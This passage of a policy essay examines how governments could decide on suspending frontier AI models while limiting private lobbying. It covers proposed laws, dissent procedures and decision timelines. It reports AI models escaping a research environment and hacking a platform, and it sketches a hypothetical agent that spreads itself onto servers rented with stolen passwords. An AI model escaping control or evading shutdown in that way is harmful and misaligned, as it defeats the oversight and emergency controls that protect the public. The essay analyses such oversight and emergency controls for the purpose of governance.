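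Advisers can protect some of their independence by writing down their own estimates before they consult a model. In an AI emergency, however, that model may come from the company whose system caused the emergency, or the attacker may have tampered with it. Some players in Robot Insurgency expected a rogue AI to have compromised ordinary telephone and internet networks. If they were right, officials could not trust a model they reached through those networks either.

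### Exercises and real leaders

Players in an exercise do not risk their jobs, face voters or owe anything to the companies they discuss. They may therefore be more willing than a cabinet secretary to recommend shutting down a profitable model or going to war. Exercises are better at revealing practical gaps, such as a missing list of vulnerable power stations, because those gaps exist whoever is in charge.

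Even a good exercise may not change what its players later advise. In September 1964, McGeorge Bundy and other senior officials took part in Sigma II, one of the war games in which bombing North Vietnam failed. Five months later, Bundy recommended sustained bombing to President Lyndon Johnson, who had not taken part in the game.

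## Rules that would make AI decisions depend less on access

Bundy's advice in 1965 shows that an exercise does not bind anyone, but a rule can require a leader's staff to hear certain people, record certain things and act by a certain date. Most of the rules below already exist in other fields, where officials and lobbyists have had time to find ways around them.

### How Fable went offline

In June 2026 the American government took about a day to force a new AI model off the market. Anthropic had released the model, Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that on Thursday Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the White House that users might be able to get past the model's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the administration had asked for the company's feedback. Wiles, Bessent,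 Cairncross and other officials met on Friday morning. In several tense calls, officials pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily.

That afternoon the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more powerful relative, Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the security concerns. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and clear process set out in law. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the model's weaknesses.

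The officials may have been right about Fable, and they discussed it as a group and spoke to the company before acting. But an outside researcher who had found the same weakness would probably have struggled to reach them so quickly, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet.

### A legal right to advise the leader

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the US president's principal military adviser. Another chief who disagrees with the chairman can submit a separate opinion, which the chairman must present at the same time as his own. The chiefs may also make recommendations to Congress after informing the defense secretary. A similar law could let the head of the government's AI testing center send assessments straight to the president, with any dissent among the testers attached.

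A right to advise does not guarantee influence. By 1961 the law already made the Joint Chiefs the president's military advisers, but they treated the Bay of Pigs as the CIA's business. A president can also replace an adviser, as Trump did when he dismissed General Charles Brown as chairman in February 2025, about 17 months into a four-year term. The right is most useful for raising unwelcome facts that staff would otherwise filter out, because the president cannot later claim that nobody mentioned them.

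### Overruling an official in writing

In Britain, the most senior civil servant in each department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If that official thinks a minister's plan is improper, unworkable or poor value for money, they can ask the minister for a written direction to go ahead. If the minister gives one, the official must carry it out, but the auditors receive the papers and the department normally publishes the direction.

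In 1991 Sir Tim Lankester, the senior official responsible for overseas aid, objected to paying for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. Ministers directed him to go ahead. The National Audit Office later examined the project, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful. Lankester's objection did not stop the dam, but the direction gave auditors and judges a clear record of who had made the decision and against what advice.

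Ministers can issue directions quickly. They did so in 2020 for several Covid-19 support schemes, after officials asked for directions because they could not show in time that the schemes were good value.

The British rule covers spending, and letting a company release an AI model costs the Treasury almost nothing. Parliament or Congress would therefore have to extend the idea to safety advice. An official can also avoid confrontation by softening the advice until the minister no longer needs to overrule it. To make this harder, testers should finish their written assessment before they learn what the leader wants.

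### Assigned and sincere dissent

Israeli intelligence failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, largely because its analysts were sure Egypt would not fight without better long-range weapons. Military intelligence then created a small office to argue against its own assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, who once ran the research division of military intelligence, writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that experienced officers staff the office and send their memoranda directly to the main decision-makers. Analysts' superiors therefore cannot quietly drop the criticism.

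Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023, which shows that leaders can receive organised criticism for decades and still share a false belief. This one failure does not show that the office is useless, since nobody can count the mistakes it prevented.

In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied only on an expert's plan. Sincere disagreement seems to work better still. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 managers and employees into groups of three. In some groups everyone already preferred the same option, and in others someone preferred a different one. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. Sincere disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported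 their favourite.

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reached a similar result in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). A person who really held the minority view stimulated more and better ideas than one playing devil's advocate. The devil's advocate could also lead people to think up new arguments for what they already believed. George Ball's colleagues in the Johnson administration gained similar reassurance about their own views by treating him as a devil's advocate, though his opposition was sincere.

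These were short tasks with little at stake, so the size of the effect in a cabinet is unknown. It is still fairly clear that a president deciding whether to release a model should hear from one expert who would release it and another who would hold it back. Appointing someone to argue a view they don't hold is a fallback for when all the experts agree.

### Custodians, private calls and conflicts of interest

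The custodian George proposed would run the debate without promoting a policy of their own. The closest existing White House role is the staff secretary, who circulates papers for comment before they reach the president. In August 2017, chief of staff John Kelly ruled that no presidential decision was final until the staff secretary had filed a cleared memorandum with Trump's signature.

Such a rule cannot stop a president from taking a call, but it gives colleagues a chance to answer the caller before the government acts. It also has a gap, because a president can put off signing something without a memorandum, and that was all David Sacks needed from Trump on 21 May 2026.

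Disclosure could cover part of the gap. In many proceedings of the Federal Communications Commission, anyone who argues a case privately to officials must file a summary, usually within two business days, so rivals can reply. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court ruled that even the president and his staff could not privately lobby a committee deciding a formal case. Congress can therefore protect some decisions from private lobbying by requiring a formal hearing, though hearings are slow and lawyers would dominate them.

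Lobbyists can evade a published list of meetings by calling or texting instead. British ministers publish their meetings with outside organisations, but in 2020 the former prime minister David Cameron lobbied ministers by text message for Greensill Capital, a finance company he advised. A useful rule for AI would also cover calls and messages, and would require the leader's office to keep the record, since people like Jensen Huang may delete theirs. Each record could be three lines long, saying who called or wrote, what they wanted and which facts they relied on.

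The same note should state the caller's financial interest. American law already bars executive branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president and vice president, and others can obtain waivers, as Sacks did in 2025. Disclosure would not have stopped Trump from meeting Huang that December, but it would have let Marco Rubio and others check Huang's claims about Chinese chips before Trump announced the sale.

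### Testers outside the leader's office

If White House aides supervise the testers, as some feared after the reported changes at CAISI, someone who persuades the aides may not need to persuade the president. A bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would add testers outside government. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a new under secretary of commerce would license "independent verification organizations". The largest developers would each have to hire one and let it see unredacted records at any time.

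Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident, including cyberattacks and models escaping their developers' control.

The verifiers would rely on business from the companies they check. Before two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, the American aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Outside verifiers are more independent than employees, but a company can still decline to renew their contract. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry, which might expose a lack of independence after a few years without preventing it.

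The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits. People could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This would keep an honest mistake from ruining a verifier, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. Congress could weaken the commercial tie between verifiers and AI companies by having the government assign verifiers to companies and pay them from a levy on the industry.

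### What happens if nobody decides

A default rule sets what happens if the leader or another official does nothing. Under American merger law, companies report large deals and wait, usually for 30 days, and may then proceed unless regulators intervene. The default is the opposite for new medicines, which a company cannot sell until the regulator approves them. The default determines whether lobbyists need officials to act or only to delay. Delay helps a company that may release an AI system unless officials object, but it helps the company's opponents if release requires approval.

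LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes the stricter default for the government's own use of AI. Congress would prohibit certain uses, and a president who wanted an exception would have to submit a detailed plan covering the system, its users and its safeguards. Congress would then have to pass a law allowing the exception. This would strongly protect against a decision made in one phone call, but it would be far too slow for companies that release models every few weeks.

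The FRONTIER Act leans towards release. The commerce secretary could quickly suspend a model with a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days at most. A longer suspension would require written findings and renewal every 90 days.

The timetable leaves a small gap for lobbying. Suppose the secretary issues a provisional order on day 0 and the company asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed. The secretary then has until day 40 to rule and cannot issue a final order before ruling. The provisional order expires on day 45. If the ruling comes on day 40, a caller has five days to persuade the secretary to do nothing and let the order lapse, which would free the model. The secretary could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts.

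### Moving the decision to someone else

Legislators can also transfer a decision from the leader to a named official or a court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) and *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describe three alternatives to the FRONTIER Act.

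| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then a court; Congress gets each order within three days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Possible triggers include evading shutdown, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
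| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No other department or official may suspend a model |
| Senate draft, September | The government, with the extent of its power unsettled | Models judged unsafe | Companies may go to federal court |

A president can still telephone a secretary to ask for a particular decision, and can dismiss one who refuses. In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration was ready to let people of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, but Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled it. Two years later a federal judge found her decision politically motivated and ordered wider sales. A court could correct a decision about AI in the same way, but AI can change a lot in two years.

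The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. The secretary must consult the under secretary, who would know more about the models, but does not need the under secretary's agreement. An order requires written reasons, but the list of what the secretary must report to Congress does not mention verifiers' warnings that led to no order. A caller who wants inaction would therefore leave less of a written record than one who wants a ban. Requiring a short written answer to every referral would fix this with little extra work.

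The bill would make its emergency section the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have made it harder for officials to make the Fable decision the way they did, though they might have found another ground, such as ordinary export policy. The bill also clashes with the Kill Switch Act, which would give a different secretary power over many of the same emergencies. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, officials could spend the first hours of a crisis arguing about who was in charge.

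### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a federal law based on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
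2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release.
3. Evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

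The second principle bears most directly on access, because Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The fourth would set a default wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, without an official having to order it each time, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. But someone would have to decide which models were capable enough to trigger the wait, so companies would have a reason to present a large advance as a small one.

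Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports government power to block models but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so new. He estimates, with high uncertainty, that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and he would like it to be longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and put off training its next model from November to January. Both steps are voluntary, so the company can reverse them.

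Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a large stake in the wording. Under its October draft, only a judge could suspend a model, which would have protected developers from White House pressure better than any rival proposal. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this requirement might also make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. A rule that shields decisions from private influence can also prevent a president from acting when there is good reason to.

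Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after it angered safety advocates. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety. By November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

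In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to an earlier essay by Amodei, objecting to giving so much power to a man whose company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. That objection is a good reason for legislators to have their own experts check every clause. It does not make the principles wrong, and several of them would cost Anthropic money.

### A model rated critical for cyberattack

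Suppose Congress combines several of these rules. A company finds in tests that its new model can break into well-defended networks without help, so it gives the model its highest rating, "critical". The law then requires a review, and the commerce secretary decides whether the company can release the model.

| Day | Who acts | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company | Its test results, rating and release plan |
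| 1 | A custodian with no policy role | A list of who must respond, including experts who sincerely favour and oppose release |
| 2–14 | Government testers and an outside verifier, working separately | Two reports, each with a level of confidence and a list of what they could not test |
| 15 | The custodian | A covering note that sends both reports, unedited, to the company, the secretary and the president |
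| 20 | The company, both sets of testers, the two experts, a bank's head of security and a specialist in criminal hackers | Minutes of a hearing before the secretary |
| 23 | The secretary | A decision with reasons |
| By day 30 | The president, if he disagrees | A signed direction, which goes to Congress within three days |

If nobody has decided by day 30, selected defenders, such as banks and software makers, may use the model to find and repair flaws. After another 30 days, the company may release the model publicly unless the secretary has signed a refusal, so officials cannot block a product indefinitely by ignoring it.

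The company's first chance to get round the rules comes before day 0, when it chooses its own rating. An executive who persuades staff to write "high" instead of "critical" avoids the review without calling anyone in government. A verifier with permanent access to the company's records might notice, but only if it looks at the right tests.

On day 22 the company's chief executive calls the president and says that a Chinese company will release an equally powerful model within two weeks. The president's office records the claim, and the intelligence agencies have a day to say whether they agree. No rule on this list fully prevents the president from then calling the secretary, who may adopt his view and sign the decision as her own. There would be no presidential direction, and the public would have to infer the pressure from the difference between her decision and the testers' reports.

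Later calls could still affect who counts as a defender. A place on the list of defenders is commercially valuable, and in the spring the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from adding companies to its list for Mythos. The testers should therefore publish the criteria for getting on the list before the first company applies.

If each day of waiting costs the company and its customers $20 million, a 30-day review costs them $600 million. Suppose an early release has a 4 per cent chance of leading to a $30 billion attack, and the review would prevent half of such attacks. The expected saving is 0.04 × 0.5 × $30 billion = $600 million, which only just covers the cost. At a 1 per cent chance, the review would cost four times what it saved. A long compulsory review therefore makes sense for models with a critical rating but not for every update, and giving defenders early access reduces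 the cost.

### An agent out of control at night

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Suppose a cloud company notices an AI agent renting servers with stolen passwords and copying itself onto them. Congress has given the homeland security secretary the power to suspend models and has required developers to build in a way to switch them off.

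- **01:50:** The cloud company calls a government duty officer, who writes down separately what it has seen and what it suspects.
- **02:05:** The duty officer calls the developer and a government tester. Before hearing the developer's explanation, the tester writes down a 30 per cent chance that the agent is spreading on its own. The developer's engineer blames a badly designed test and asks for time until morning.
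- **02:30:** A deputy whom the secretary authorised in advance suspends the model for 12 hours. If the deputy has not answered by 02:45, the next official on the list decides. If nobody has decided by 03:00, the suspension starts automatically.
- **03:00:** Staff wake the president and hand him one page with the facts, the tester's estimate, the developer's view and instructions for cancelling the order.
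- **03:30:** The secretary confers with the commerce secretary, the director of national intelligence and the tester. The developer answers questions and then leaves the call.
- **04:10:** The developer's chief executive telephones the president and says that 200 hospitals rely on the model.
- **04:40:** After checking with several hospitals, the secretary exempts them under close monitoring and keeps the rest of the order in force.
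- **08:00:** The government tells the public and sends Congress the order.
- **14:30:** The suspension ends unless the secretary renews it in writing.

The deputy can justify suspending the model without being sure that the agent is out of control. If the 12-hour suspension costs $60 million, and an out-of-control agent would do another $1 billion of damage by morning, suspension is the better choice whenever the chance that the agent is out of control exceeds 6 per cent ($60 million divided by $1 billion). The tester's estimate is five times that. The calculation would change if the model ran hospital equipment or the electricity grid, so before an emergency officials need a list of customers who use it in these ways.

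Under the default, stalling the deputy at 02:30 no longer helps, because suspension follows if there is no answer. The chief executive can still reach the president at 04:10, and in this case the call improves the decision. The president might instead have lifted the whole order at once. He could still do so, but he would have to sign a direction, and the tester would have a chance to object first.

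By early afternoon the incentives have reversed, because the order will lapse at 14:30 unless someone renews it. The developer needs only to keep the secretary uncertain until then. A better rule would keep the order in force until the tester confirmed that the agent had stopped, with a limit of perhaps three days so that the tester could not prolong the suspension indefinitely. Neither rule would help much if the agent ran on an open-weight model that people had already copied onto computers abroad.

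### The leader's right to choose advisers

Voters elect the president or the party that chooses the prime minister, not the testers, custodians or verifiers. A leader may reasonably believe that the official advisers all share the same mistake and want to ask a friend, a critic or the head of a company. In March 2020, Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, and a few colleagues probably hastened a move to a Covid lockdown that the formal system was making too slowly. A law forbidding presidents to take calls from such people would probably be unconstitutional in the United States, and nobody could enforce it.

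Most of these rules leave the leader free to listen to anyone, but add a second opinion, a written record or a short delay before the government acts. A signed direction also strengthens democratic control, because voters and legislators can see that the president made the choice and what advice he rejected.

Giving the decision to a secretary or a judge does limit the president, so it needs a better justification. Legislators are elected too, and they have long let officials approve medicines and aircraft. The case for delegating is good when the question is mainly technical, such as whether a model can break into a power company. It is much weaker for deciding whether to seek China's help or accuse it of an attack. These choices involve war, alliances and the country's other aims, and voters should be able to hold a leader responsible for them.

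Formal procedures can also silence people. SAGE's minutes left out minority views, although its meetings were orderly and its members expert. Since the Vietnam era, the State Department has had a channel through which diplomats can send dissent to its leaders. When about 1,000 of them used it in January 2017 to oppose Trump's travel ban, his press secretary replied that they could "get with the program" or "go". Attaching dissent to the main paper, as the law governing the Joint Chiefs requires, gives it a better chance of being considered than sending it through a separate channel that leaders can ignore, but still does little to protect dissenters whose superiors can end their careers.

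Congress would also have to get such rules past the president they would bind. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee, and it will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto any regulation of AI. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now support a safety law, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump may therefore have to be persuaded to accept limits on his own discretion, and the heads of AI companies will be among the people trying to persuade him.
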